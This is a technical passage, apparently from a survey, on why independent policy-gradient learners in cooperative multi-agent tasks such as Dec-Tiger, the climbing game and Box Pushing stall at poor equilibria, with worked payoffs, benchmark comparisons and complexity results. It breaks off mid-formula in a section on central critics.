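where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive. However large $k$ is, the two losses outweigh the interaction once the departures are small enough. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) extends this result to longer tasks in which all the agents see the state.

For simplicity, Peshkin and colleagues exclude equilibria on the boundary of the parameter space from their proof. This rules out deterministic policies, which lie on that boundary and require infinite weights under the softmax rule. The claim is right in this important case, but it can fail in the cases the proof covers.

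### Optima that one agent could leave alone

Peshkin and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that some local optima are not Nash equilibria. They describe a value function with two peaks along one agent's parameter. An agent on the lower peak would gain by jumping to the higher one, but every small step lowers the value.

In the coordination game from their experiment, learning can stop at a policy that is not the team's best. Suppose agent 1 always takes the safe branch, worth 5. On the risky branch (10 for a match, −10 for a mismatch), it would choose at random, while agent 2 would choose $a$ 90% of the time. If agent 1 switched to the risky branch and always chose $a$, the team would earn 8 on average. But taking the risky branch slightly more often lowers the value, because agent 1 still chooses almost at random there. Improving its choice on that branch has no effect while it never goes there.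 Agent 1 gains only if it makes both changes and makes them large enough.

If agent 2 chose $a$ between 25% and 75% of the time, agent 1 could earn at most 5 on the risky branch, so staying on the safe branch would be a Nash equilibrium.

Limited observation also creates poor local optima, even where the agent visits every state. *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* (DeWeese and Qu, 2026) describes an agent that moves between a left and a right position but cannot tell which one it is in. At each step it chooses "right" with probability $\theta$ and "left" otherwise. The penalty is 2 for changing position, 1 for staying on the left and 0 for staying on the right. The discount factor is 0.8, and the agent starts on the left 60% of the time. Always choosing left ($\theta = 0$) is a local optimum, although its expected discounted penalty is 5.4, compared with 1.2 for always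 choosing right.

Suppose the agent is on the left. Staying there forever costs 5. Going right once and then returning for good costs 6.8, because the agent incurs the cost of two moves and spends no time on the free side. The agent has to choose right four times in a row before the trip lowers the total cost, to about 4.5. But a run with $m$ right choices has a probability of roughly $\theta^m$, so near $\theta = 0$ the gradient depends almost entirely on runs with a single right choice, which mostly raise the cost. An agent that starts with $\theta$ below about 0.32 ends up always choosing left.

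If the agent could see its position, it would avoid this trap. It would first learn to stay on the right whenever it was already there, and moving right from the left would then carry a penalty of only 2. The blind agent cannot learn what to do in each position separately, because it has one probability for both. Each member of a team is in the same situation when its teammates' policies are fixed. Zhang and colleagues give an example with several agents in which the gradient is zero but one agent could still gain by changing its policy alone.

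### The climbing game

Learning can get stuck at some poor equilibria even when nothing is hidden from the agents. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced a one-shot game that is now a standard test. Two agents each choose one of three actions and share the following reward.

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B | Agent 2: C |
|---|---|---|---|
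| **Agent 1: A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

The best outcome is for both agents to choose A. If both start by choosing at random, agent 1 averages −6.3 with A, −7.7 with B and 3.7 with C, while agent 2 averages −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 for the same actions. Each agent's gradient therefore increases the probability of C, which never leads to a penalty.

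Once agent 1 mostly chooses C, agent 2 does better with B, for a reward of 6 instead of 5. Agent 1 then does better with B as well, for 7 instead of 6. Claus and Boutilier observed this path when they trained the agents by Q-learning, and both agents stayed at B. Both agents choosing B is a strict equilibrium in deterministic actions, so it is also a local optimum for DGD. If agent 2 is choosing between A and B, A is agent 1's best action only when agent 2 chooses A more than 77% of the time.

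This problem is called relative overgeneralisation. Agents settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions do better on average across everything a partner might do. That average is correct, so collecting more data would not help. In a grid world in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ordinary learners often settled on the safer of two equilibria even when they used exact action values. *Multiagent Soft Q-Learning* (2018) shows that policy-gradient methods have the same weakness when actions are continuous, as with a steering angle.

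Seeing the partner's actions does not solve the problem either. Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed each other's actions and learned the value of every joint action. These agents did little better, because they still chose their actions by averaging over what the partner had done in the past.

Whether agents learn the team's best action depends on the number of harmless alternatives as well as the size of the penalty. In an example from *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the team earns 3 if both agents choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. A is the better choice if the partner chooses it more than 40% of the time. With three actions, a random partner chooses A only a third of the time, so both agents learn to avoid it. With only A and one alternative, a random partner chooses A half the time, so both agents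 learn to choose it.

Garrido-Merchán describes a two-action game as the minimal form of this problem. The team earns $K$ if both agents choose 1, nothing if both choose 0, and $-P$ if they differ. Both choosing 0 is a poor equilibrium, but agents that start at random would avoid it. Against a random partner, each action has the same chance of a mismatch, so 1 has the higher expected payoff however large $P$ is. In the climbing game, agents that start at random fail because they can avoid the penalties by choosing C.

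### Is always listening an equilibrium in Dec-Tiger?

In Dec-Tiger, listening is the safe action. If both agents always listen, the team loses 2 points per step and never finds the treasure. Whether always listening is an equilibrium depends on how much each agent can remember.

Suppose agent 2 always listens, and agent 1 believes with probability $b$ that the treasure is behind a certain door. Opening that door alone earns 9 if agent 1 is right and −101 if it is wrong, so it beats listening when

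$$9b - 101(1-b) > -2, \qquad \text{or } b > 0.9.$$

Opening has no later cost here, because a team that goes back to listening loses 2 points per step wherever the tiger is.

After one sound, agent 1 is 85% sure. Opening then earns −7.5 on average, which is 5.5 worse than listening. After two sounds that agree, its confidence is

$$\frac{0.85^2}{0.85^2 + 0.15^2} \approx 0.97,$$

and opening earns about +5.7, which is 7.7 better than listening.

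A memoryless controller can use only the latest sound, so it can locate the tiger with at most 85% accuracy. For a pair of such controllers, always listening is a strict Nash equilibrium. It is also a local optimum, because giving each agent a small probability of opening a door causes a loss proportional to that probability, while any benefit from both opening the same door at once is proportional to the product of the two small probabilities.

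If an agent can remember two sounds, always listening is no longer an equilibrium. Always listening earns −6 over three steps, and agent 1 can raise this to about −0.3 by listening twice and then opening a door if the sounds agree.

An agent may have enough memory and still not use it. Suppose its finite-state controller has several nodes, but the agent listens in every node and the sounds do not affect which node comes next. Making the transitions depend on the sounds would change nothing while the agent still listens in every node. Opening a door in one of the nodes would be a guess, because the node carries no information about the tiger. Agent 1 would gain by making both changes together, but small changes of both kinds still lower the return. The controller is therefore at a local optimum that is not an equilibrium, as in Theorem 3.

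### When the better action has become too rare

Even if an agent has a separate probability for every history, it can take a very long time to stop always listening. Under the softmax rule, the gradient for an action's weight is proportional to the action's current probability. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that agent 1 opens the right door after hearing the tiger on the left twice. That pair of sounds occurs in about 37% of runs. Each exact gradient step with learning rate $\alpha$ raises the weight for opening and lowers the weight for listening by about the same amount, so the log-odds of opening rise by about

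$$2\,\alpha \times 0.37 \times 7.7 \times \epsilon \approx 5.7\,\alpha\,\epsilon.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the probability takes about 1,900 steps to reach one half from a starting value of $\epsilon = 0.01$, and about 175,000 steps from $\epsilon = 0.0001$. An agent that learns from samples would then try the action only about once in 27,000 runs, and the team would lose 101 points in about 3% of those attempts.

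The agents can easily make the action this rare by themselves. Early in training, agent 2 opens doors at random, which moves the tiger and replaces the informative sounds with random ones. Two matching sounds then leave agent 1 only about 65% sure where the tiger is, so opening a door is worse than listening, and agent 1 learns not to do it. By the time agent 2 has learned to listen, opening a door after two matching sounds would be worthwhile, but agent 1 hardly ever tries it.

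Softmax probabilities never reach exactly zero, so escape from a suboptimal policy is always possible in principle, as in the coordination experiment, but there is no upper limit on how long it can take.

### Symmetry and saddle points

A team can also stall because its members are too similar. For example, in the game where two agents earn 1 for making different choices, agents that start with the same probabilities and follow exact gradients end up choosing at random. *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves more generally that, when all the agents see the state, an equilibrium in which every agent gives every action a positive probability is a saddle point, unless all joint policies are equally good.

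*Why do policy gradient methods work so well in cooperative MARL?* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) studies a larger version called the permutation game. Each of $N$ agents chooses one of $N$ actions, and the team earns 1 if all the choices are different. With four agents there are 24 equally good solutions. If all four must use the same policy and have nothing to tell them apart, their best strategy is to choose uniformly at random, which succeeds 9.4% of the time. Agents with separate policies can learn any of the 24 solutions, and their starting parameters strongly affect which one they reach.

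Sampling noise normally moves separate learners off the saddle, but in a large team they may move very slowly. Two agents benefit from making different choices only if the others fill the remaining places. When everyone chooses at random, this is certain in a team of two, but has a probability of 0.125 in a team of four and about 0.0004 in a team of ten. The force separating the agents weakens by the same factor.

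Some common training methods strengthen the pull towards symmetry. Many learners receive a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random their choices are, to keep them exploring. In the two-agent game, an entropy bonus with a weight above 0.5 makes the saddle the only point where learning stops. Both agents then keep choosing at random, and the team earns 0.5 on average instead of 1.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, prove a general version of this effect. They assume a separate softmax parameter for every action after every history. In any Dec-POMDP, if the entropy weight is high enough, exact gradient learning with infinitely small steps then reaches the same joint policy from every starting point. That policy respects all the task's symmetries, so the agents treat interchangeable options alike.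 They originally claimed the same for learning from noisy samples, but found a mistake in that part of the proof and now offer it only as a conjecture.

Even when learning has only one stopping point, it may not be a good one. In one example, two agents earn 2 if both choose the first action or both choose the second, −2 if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 if either chooses a third action. Teams learn one of the solutions worth 2 when the entropy weight is up to about 1, but at 1.2 or more their most likely choice is the third action, worth 1.

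The symmetric solution has an advantage when agents from separately trained teams work together. If one team has settled on the first action and another on the second, a mixed pair earns −2. Forkel and colleagues tested this in two-player Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. With a low entropy weight of 0.01, partners that had trained together averaged 24.51, but partners from different training runs averaged only 15.45. With a weight of 0.05, the averages were 24.48 and 24.45, so the higher weight nearly closed the gap while lowering the score of partners trained together by only 0.03 points.

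A high entropy weight can reduce performance much more in other tasks. In Yokai, another cooperative game, separately trained agents became compatible only when the entropy weight was so high that they barely learned to play. For a team that always trains and acts together, breaking the symmetry is often the right choice.

### What the convergence proofs assume

Much of the theory of independent policy gradients concerns Markov potential games. These are multi-step games in which a single function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its policy alone. A team with a shared reward qualifies because the team's value is such a function.

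For these games, *Gradient play in stochastic games* proves that the points where gradient learning stops are exactly the Nash equilibria, and that learning with exact gradients and a suitable step size converges to them. The proof rests on an inequality called gradient domination. If agent $i$ changes its policy from $\theta_i$ to $\theta_i'$ while its teammates keep theirs, then

$$V(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}) - V(\theta_i, \theta_{-i}) \;\le\; M \max_{\bar\theta_i}\, (\bar\theta_i - \theta_i)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_i} V(\theta).$$

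The left-hand side is the gain from the change. The right-hand side is the largest gain that the current slope predicts, multiplied by $M$, which measures how much a change of policy can alter how often a state is visited. If the slope predicts no gain for any policy, the agent cannot do better by changing only its own policy. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (2022) proves a similar property for games in which the agents' interests may conflict.

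The proof requires that every agent sees the full state, that each agent has a separate probability for each action in each state, and that the team has some chance of visiting every state under every joint policy. Local observation rules out the first two. An agent that cannot tell two states apart has to use the same probabilities in both, so a gain in one can cancel a loss in the other. This happens in DeWeese and Qu's example, where the slope predicts no gain at $\theta = 0$ although a much better policy exists. The coordination game violates the third requirement because a team that always takes the safe branch never visits the risky one.

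Memory can partly restore the guarantee. If agent $i$'s teammates keep their policies fixed and it remembers its whole history, it faces an ordinary single-agent problem with its histories as the states. But the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. The agent's choices also affect how often each history occurs. As its probability of taking certain actions falls towards zero, the histories that follow them become extremely rare, and $M$ can grow without limit.

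Even when all the requirements hold, the guarantee is only for a Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues give a one-state example in which two agents earn 2 for matching on $a$, 1 for matching on $b$ and nothing otherwise. If they choose $a$ with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the value is

$$V = 1 - p - q + 3pq.$$

Each agent learns to avoid $a$ if its partner chooses it less than a third of the time. If the agents follow the exact gradient in small steps, they end up at the worse solution whenever $p + q$ starts below 2/3, which is true of about 22% of possible starting points. A central learner that assigned a probability to each pair of actions would not get stuck this way, because it could shift probability directly from matching on $b$ to matching on $a$.

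Separate learning scales better with the number of agents. Its bound on the number of gradient steps grows with the total number of actions across agents, while a central learner's bound grows with the number of joint actions. Ten agents with five actions each have 50 actions in total but almost 10 million joint actions. However, the central learner's bound is for finding the best policy, while the separate learners' bound is only for finding an equilibrium. When the agents have to estimate their gradients, halving the permitted distance from equilibrium also multiplies the bound on the number of samples by 64.

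### What computational hardness implies

Better learning rules can avoid some of these traps, but no practical method can avoid all of them. According to Oliehoek and Amato, Daniel Bernstein and colleagues proved that finding the best joint policy for a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, and NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Computer scientists have proved that no deterministic algorithm solves NEXP-complete problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They strongly believe, but have not proved, that the same is true of algorithms that use random samples, as DGD does.

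Accepting a slightly worse policy does not make the problem easier in general, because finding a joint policy within a fixed distance of the best value is also NEXP-complete. With an infinite horizon, no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs. The problem remains hard even when the agents' combined observations would reveal the exact state, as long as each agent has only its own part.

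This means that on some tasks, however well someone tunes DGD, the agents will stop short of the best joint policy, take impractically long to reach it, or need controllers too large to store. Otherwise, a modest number of quickly computed gradient steps would always lead to the best joint policy, which would solve a problem that almost certainly has no fast solution. Small controllers can be stored, but the best ones may perform far worse than the best joint policy, and even these are hard to find.

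These results concern the worst case, and some kinds of task are easier. Suppose each agent fully observes its own part of the state, these parts together make up the whole state, and no agent's actions affect another's part or observations. Finding the best joint policy is then NP-complete. If the rewards are also independent, each agent can solve its own part separately in polynomial time.

DGD also fails on some problems that are easy to solve centrally. The climbing game has only nine joint actions, and a central planner could find the best one by reading the payoff table. DGD misses it because each agent judges its actions by how well they work with its partner's current policy.

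## Why can the team's value fall as the horizon grows?

A team's value can fall as the horizon grows, even though a longer task gives it more chances to earn rewards. Wu, Zilberstein and Chen (2010), in *Rollout Sampling Policy Iteration for Decentralized POMDPs*, found a task where this happened to the value of DGD's policies. Later experiments with independent learners show much larger falls in Dec-Tiger. Most of the fall there occurs because a team that has settled on a losing policy loses reward at every step, so its total loss grows with the length of the task. Longer tasks also make learning harder, but that is a separate problem with different remedies.

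### The original result and two later ones

Wu and colleagues compared DGD with DecRSPI, their own method for training separate controllers centrally in a simulator. They used three two-robot tasks with horizons from 10 to 100: meeting on a small grid, a Mars rover mission, and Cooperative Box Pushing, in which the robots push boxes to their destinations on a 3 by 4 grid. DGD did much worse than DecRSPI on all three. In Box Pushing, DGD's value also fell as the horizon grew, which they call interesting but do not explain.

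This evidence is thin because Wu and colleagues plot the curve without giving exact values and do not report DGD's controller size, learning rate or number of training episodes. The curve could reflect a weakness of DGD or too little training at long horizons.

Two later studies give exact values. Dibangoye and Buffet (2018), in *Learning to Act in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, ran distributed REINFORCE (another name for DGD) for at most 100,000 episodes or five hours per task. Peralez, Delage and colleagues (2024), in *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, tested longer horizons with advantage actor–critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method with a learned critic. They allowed one hour on a single processor core and reported the best of three runs, so a typical run would have scored lower. Their appendix gives the settings for their own planner but not A2C's memory, network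 or learning rate.

### Paying for every extra step

Dec-Tiger resets after a team opens a door, and *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (2026) notes that this reset exists to keep the game going. The team must therefore act at every extra step, and listening loses 2 points. Even the best known value sometimes falls slightly as the horizon grows, as it does from 5.19 at horizon 3 to 4.80 at horizon 4.

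The value of 5.19 in Dec-Tiger comes from a three-step routine. Both agents listen twice, then each opens the door opposite the sounds if its two sounds agree and listens again if they don't. The first two steps lose 4 points and the third earns 9.19 on average. The team can then repeat the routine, and two rounds earn 10.38, the best known value at horizon 6. Mostly repeating it also works well in long games. At horizon 100, 32 rounds plus one round of the best four-step policy earn 170.90, almost exactly the best known value of 170.91.

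The independent learners failed to repeat it. The table compares their values with those of a team that always listens. The REINFORCE results are from Dibangoye and Buffet, and the A2C results are from Peralez and colleagues.

| Horizon | Learner | Learner's value | Always listening | Best known value | Learner's gain over listening | Best known gain over listening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
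| 3 | REINFORCE | 5.0 | −6 | 5.19 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 4 | REINFORCE | 4.6 | −8 | 4.80 | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 5 | REINFORCE | 2.2 | −10 | 7.02 | 12.2 | 17.0 |
| 6 | REINFORCE | 0.3 | −12 | 10.38 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| 7 | REINFORCE | −1.7 | −14 | 9.99 | 12.3 | 24.0 |
| 10 | A2C | −0.78 | −20 | 15.18 | 19.2 | 35.2 |
| 20 | A2C | −25.08 | −40 | 30.37 | 14.9 | 70.4 |
| 40 | A2C | −62.23 | −80 | 67.09 | 17.8 | 147.1 |
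| 100 | A2C | −184.71 | −200 | 170.91 | 15.3 | 370.9 |

The learners' gain over always listening hardly depends on the horizon. When both agents open the right door, the team earns 20 instead of −2, so one joint opening can add at most 22 points. The learners all gain between 11 and 19 points, about what a team would gain by opening a door once and listening the rest of the time. At horizon 10, for example, two agents that listened nine times and then each opened the door favoured by most of the sounds they had heard would earn about 0.65, slightly more than A2C did.

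This is an inference from the totals, since neither study reports which actions the agents took. A mixture of good and bad openings could produce the same values. But the inference explains why REINFORCE's value fell by about 2.1 points per step between horizons 4 and 7, which is close to the penalty for listening. Independent Q-learning did slightly better than A2C at the longer horizons. Its gain over listening grew from about 19 at horizon 10 to 35 at horizon 100, less than a tenth of the best known gain.

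The same arithmetic applies to the infinite-horizon game, where always listening is worth $-2/(1-0.9) = -20$ with a discount factor of 0.9. REINFORCE scored −19.9, while the best known value is 13.44. Using the three-step routine once and then listening forever would have earned about −10.9, so the agents had probably learned to listen almost all the time.

If each step has its own decision rule, the agents also have to learn to stop listening, separately for each step where opening a door would be better.

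### A more expensive habit

Some teams lost far more than 2 points per step. Peralez and colleagues also tested a five-agent version of Dec-Tiger. Each agent that opens the right door earns the team 4 points, and each one that listens loses it 0.4. If one agent opens the wrong door, the team loses 100 points, but the penalty shrinks as more agents make the same mistake, to 50 if all five do. If all five agents always listen, the team still loses 2 points per step.

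A2C scored −30 at horizon 2 and −126.62 at horizon 10. Always listening would have scored −4 and −20. A2C lost between 12 and 16 points per step at all five tested horizons, likely because the agents mostly opened the same door together without knowing where the tiger was. If all five agents do this at every step, they gain 20 half the time and lose 50 half the time, for an average of −15 per step. Over two steps that gives −30, which is exactly A2C's score at horizon 2.

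This is a Nash equilibrium, although it is much worse than listening. If one agent listened while the other four kept opening their usual door, the average would fall to about −21, because the penalty for a wrong opening is larger when fewer agents share the mistake. The listener would also learn nothing, since a door opens at every step and all the sounds are random.

### Why the value rises in the later Box Pushing results

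In later Box Pushing results, unlike Wu and colleagues', the team's value rose with the horizon. REINFORCE's value rose from 17.6 at horizon 3 to 54.7 at horizon 10, while the best known value rose from 66.08 to 223.74. A2C's value rose from 54.69 at horizon 10 to 599.97 at horizon 100, while the best known value rose from 224.26 to 2,366.21. Both learners reached roughly a quarter of the best known value at each end of these ranges.

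The usual version of the benchmark gives 100 points for a large box, which the robots must push together, and 10 for a small box, which either can push alone. REINFORCE's value stayed near 18 at horizons 3 and 4, near 36 from 5 to 7, and near 54 from 8 to 10. This suggests that each robot had learned to push a small box and go back for another. The strategy is poor, but each repetition adds points, so the value rises with the horizon even as the team falls further behind.

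Moving to the large box requires both robots to change several actions, and the policy gradient can miss such a plan even without noise. DeWeese and Qu call the policy gradient myopic for this reason.

DGD's value in Wu and colleagues' experiment may have fallen because the robots lost points on average in the added steps, or because they played worse throughout the longer task. The first is possible because the benchmark's usual version deducts a small number of points per step and more for pushing against a wall or an object that won't move. But the later learners' values rose in the same benchmark, so the fall probably had more to do with how Wu and colleagues trained or configured DGD than with the method itself.

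### Costly steps and worse learning

Let $V_T$ be the value of a team trained for horizon $T$, and $V_{T'}$ the value of another team trained for a longer horizon $T'$. If $E$ is what the second team earns in its first $T$ steps and $L$ is what it earns in the remaining ones, then

$$V_{T'} - V_T = (E - V_T) + L.$$

The first term measures how the longer task changed the early play. The second is the contribution of the added steps, which can be negative even if the team plays the early steps just as well.

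In Dec-Tiger, a team could always reuse its policy for the shorter task and then listen until the end, losing 2 points per added step. Its value can therefore fall by that much without any decline in learning, and only a larger fall shows that the learners did worse than they could have by reusing the shorter policy. A2C's value fell by 24.3 between horizons 10 and 20, which is 4.3 more than the 20-point loss from listening. It fell by 37.2 over the next 20 steps, less than the 40 points from listening, and by 122.5 over the following 60, slightly more than the 120 points from listening. Worse learning explains a few points of the decline at most, and the added steps explain well over a hundred.

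The five-agent game is a clearer case of worse learning. Independent Q-learning scored −14.97 at horizon 8, slightly better than always listening. At horizon 10 its best run scored −131.91, although the agents could have scored about −19 by keeping their eight-step policy and listening twice more.

Learning can also get worse even when the value rises. Independent Q-learning earned 223.48 in Box Pushing at horizon 10, close to the best known value. At horizon 20 it earned 254.41, only 31 points more, while the best known value more than doubled to 470.43. In the Mars rover task, A2C's total rose from 17.90 at horizon 10 to 152.52 at horizon 100, but its average reward per step fell by 15%, compared with only about 2% for the best known reward per step.

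### Noise from later rewards

Longer tasks make the gradient estimate noisier because each action's score multiplies more rewards that the action did not affect. This is easy to calculate in a version of the adding game that one agent plays for $T$ steps. At each step, the agent chooses 0 or 1 and earns a reward equal to its choice, and the steps do not affect one another.

Suppose the agent has a layered controller, with a separate parameter for each step, and initially chooses at random. The score at step $t$ is again $x_t = a_t - \tfrac12$. DGD multiplies it by the rewards from step $t$ onwards. With the average of those rewards as the baseline, the estimate is

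$$\hat g_t = x_t \sum_{k=t}^{T-1} x_k = \tfrac14 + x_t \sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1} x_k.$$

The true gradient is 1/4 at any horizon. Each later step adds a random term with mean zero and variance 1/16, just as each teammate did in the original game. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the gradient therefore takes

$$M_t = 100\,(T - 1 - t)$$

episodes for any step before the last. The first step needs 900 episodes at horizon 10 and 9,900 at horizon 100. For the early steps, the number of episodes thus grows roughly in proportion to $T$. The last step has no later rewards, so one episode gives its gradient exactly. Each episode also contains $T$ steps, which means that the total amount of simulated experience grows roughly with $T^2$.

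In other tasks with independent rewards, too, $T$ times as many rewards add about $T$ times the variance, while the gradient for any one step stays the same. The effects of team size and horizon multiply, so with $N$ agents playing the adding game for $T$ steps, the first step needs $100(NT-1)$ episodes, or 99,900 for ten agents and 100 steps.

Using the same parameters at every step removes this growth when the same behaviour is right throughout. If the agent in the adding game has one parameter for all $T$ steps, its gradient is $T/4$ and the variance of its estimate is $T(T-1)/32$. The number of episodes is then

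$$M = 50\,\frac{T-1}{T},$$

which stays below 50 however long the task is. Pooling experience across agents had a similar effect. Recurrent neural networks use the same weights at every step, so they can benefit from this kind of sharing, although a task in which different steps require different behaviour offers less to share.

Noise in the rewards can slow learning early in training, but it is not what keeps a team listening. In Dec-Tiger, the rewards under random play are independent from step to step, with a standard deviation of about 52 at each step and about 519 for the total over 100 steps. This makes it hard for an agent to detect that opening a door after two matching sounds would earn 7.7 points more than listening. But once both agents always listen, every run earns exactly $-2T$, with no noise. A critic should also remove much of the noise from later rewards, and A2C's value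 still fell.

### Histories that outgrow memory

An agent with a fixed amount of memory has to discard more of its history as the task gets longer. Before the last step of Dec-Tiger, there are 512 possible sequences of sounds at horizon 10 and more than 500,000 at horizon 20. If a controller had a separate decision for every sequence, 100,000 episodes would provide about 200 samples, on average, for each final decision at horizon 10 and none for most of those at horizon 20. A smaller controller gets more samples for each of its nodes, but it may discard information that it needs.

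*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) limits each agent to a fixed number of memory states and computes its policy from a full model of the task, so sampling noise does not affect the results. Agents with more memory states performed better. In Dec-Tiger, an agent with one memory state can act only on its latest sound. Opening a door on that evidence loses more points on average than listening, which also loses points, so the team's value falls with each step added to the horizon.

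With two memory states, the agents can use the three-step routine, and their value can rise with the horizon. Two states are enough for an agent to remember, when it hears the second sound, whether the first came from the left or the right. Sinha and colleagues' agents also have a separate decision rule for each time step, so they don't need memory to count the steps. An agent without separate rules could repeat the routine with a six-node controller, which has one node for the first listen, two for the second, and three for the last step, in which the agent opens the left door, opens the right door or listens.

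A pair of these six-node controllers earns about 13.45 in the endless game with a discount factor of 0.9, which matches the best known value to within rounding. Good play in Dec-Tiger therefore doesn't require more memory as the horizon grows. An agent with too little memory will lose more as the task gets longer, but one with six suitable nodes can play well for any number of steps if it can learn to use them. Other tasks may require more memory at longer horizons.

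### Fixed training budgets

Experiments often set the same training limit at every horizon. Dibangoye and Buffet allowed at most 100,000 episodes, however long the task. Peralez and colleagues limited time instead, so if each step takes equally long to simulate, a learner gets only a tenth as many episodes at horizon 100 as at horizon 10. A layered controller might need about ten times as many episodes at the longer horizon. Some of the difference in results between short and long horizons may therefore come from these limits.

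The team's value can also fall with central training. Dibangoye and Buffet's own method, oSARSA, chooses decision rules for the whole team and can find near-optimal policies given enough resources. In Dec-Tiger it reached 6.99 at horizon 5, close to the best known value of 7.02, but only 2.34 at horizon 6, where the best known value was 10.38. Dibangoye and Buffet say that on the hardest problems it stopped before converging.

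More training time would not help every learner, though. In the Mars rover task at horizons 20 and 40, Peralez and colleagues found that both A2C and independent Q-learning levelled off far below the best known values. The learners had apparently got stuck at poor solutions before the one-hour limit.

### When a longer task does little harm

Independent learners stay close to the best known values in weakly coupled tasks, where an agent can do useful work without much coordination. The table shows A2C's value as a percentage of the highest value any method achieved in Peralez and colleagues' experiments, all with two agents.

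| Task | Horizon 10 | Horizon 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling robots | 98.8 | 99.9 |
| Meeting on a 3 by 3 grid | 100.0 | 97.9 |
| Sharing a broadcast channel | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| Meeting on a 2 by 2 grid | 82.8 | 69.3 |
| Mars rover | 68.0 | 59.4 |
| Box Pushing | 24.4 | 25.4 |

In the recycling task, robots collect waste and decide when to recharge their batteries. A2C fell short of the best known value by 0.38 points at horizons 10, 20 and 40, and by 0.39 at horizon 100. The gap barely grew with the horizon, so A2C did not repeat the same mistake at every step. Dibangoye and Buffet likewise found REINFORCE within 0.03 of the best known values on the 3 by 3 grid at every horizon from 6 to 10.

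A long horizon therefore isn't enough to cause a large loss. Coupling affects the loss even within the recycling task, because all the robots must try to pick up a large item at the same time. With two robots, A2C earned 98.8% of the best known value at horizon 10. With three it earned 54%, and with seven 46%.

### How much data a guarantee requires

Banerjee, Lyle and colleagues (2012), in *Sample Bounded Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized POMDPs*, calculated how much experience guarantees a nearly optimal response to a fixed partner. In their method, the agents take turns learning. The learner tries every action after each history of its own actions and observations that it encounters, until it has good estimates of the rewards and its next observation.

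Let $|A|$ be the number of actions available to each agent and $|\Omega|$ the number of observations. If the learner has to try each action $N$ times after every full-length history, one turn takes at least

$$N\,|\Omega|^{T-1}\,|A|^{T}$$

episodes. In their guarantee, $N$ also grows exponentially with the horizon. The learner cannot see what its partner has observed, so each estimate has to average over all the histories that the partner might have had, and there are more of these at every step. The resulting bound on the learning effort is of order

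$$T^3\,|A|^{T}\,|\Omega|^{3T-1}.$$

In Dec-Tiger, with three actions and two sounds, each extra step multiplies the exponential part by $3 \times 2^3 = 24$.

This much experience is sufficient but may be far more than necessary. For an error of at most 1 point with 90% confidence at horizon 3, the formula requires $N$ to be at least about 20 billion, but in the experiments $N = 200$ was enough to find the best policy. Banerjee and colleagues point out that a learner can settle on the right actions long before it has accurate estimates of their values.

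In the experiments, the number of episodes needed still rose steeply with the horizon. The agents solved Dec-Tiger at horizon 4 with $N = 1{,}000$ but did not reliably solve it at horizon 5 with the same $N$. The formula for the minimum number of episodes gives 21,600 per turn for the successful horizon-3 case, 648,000 at horizon 4 and about 3.9 million at horizon 5. Two Q-learners that learned at the same time, with as many episodes as the turn-taking agents, solved horizon 3 but not horizon 4.

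The exponential bound does not apply directly to DGD, which adjusts a controller without estimating the value of every action after every history. DGD can therefore make progress with much less data, but it guarantees only a local optimum, which may not even be a best response to the partner's policy.

The need for data does not grow this quickly in every task. In a two-robot recycling task, Banerjee and colleagues found that the average error shrank as the horizon increased from 3 to 5, even with $N$ fixed. They attribute this partly to histories that can never occur, which made up 28% of the total at horizon 3 and 48% at horizon 5. In Dec-Tiger, by contrast, all histories are possible. The recycling agents still almost always stopped at a local optimum, so their average error never reached zero, even with more data.

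## What do methods that avoid these failures do differently?

Several methods avoid some of the failures of distributed gradient descent (DGD) by training the controllers centrally, but no method avoids all of them. After training, the agents still act only on their own observations. Central critics change how the learner estimates the gradient. Rollout methods replace small gradient steps with a direct search over one agent's choices, and occupancy-state methods search over the whole team's choices. Wider searches can escape more of the poor policies where DGD stops, but they need more information and handle fewer agents.

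### The gradient with a central critic

DGD multiplies each score by the rewards that happened to follow. A central critic replaces those sampled rewards with an average. Let $Q_t(s, \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ be the expected discounted reward from step $t$ onwards, given the true state, all the agents' histories and all their actions. The policy gradient theorem for Dec-POMDPs is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, Q_t(s_t, \mathbf{h}_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})\right].$$

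The score depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action, which are already part of $\mathbf{h}_t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$. Replacing the later rewards with their average given $\mathbf{h}_t$ and $\mathbf{a}_t$ therefore leaves the average gradient unchanged. This means a controller that uses only its own agent's history can learn from a critic that uses the histories and actions of all agents.

The critic doesn't even have to represent how the agents' actions interact. Suppose it is a sum with one part per agent,

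$$\hat Q(s, \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = b(s, \mathbf{h}) + \sum_{i} w_i^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i),$$

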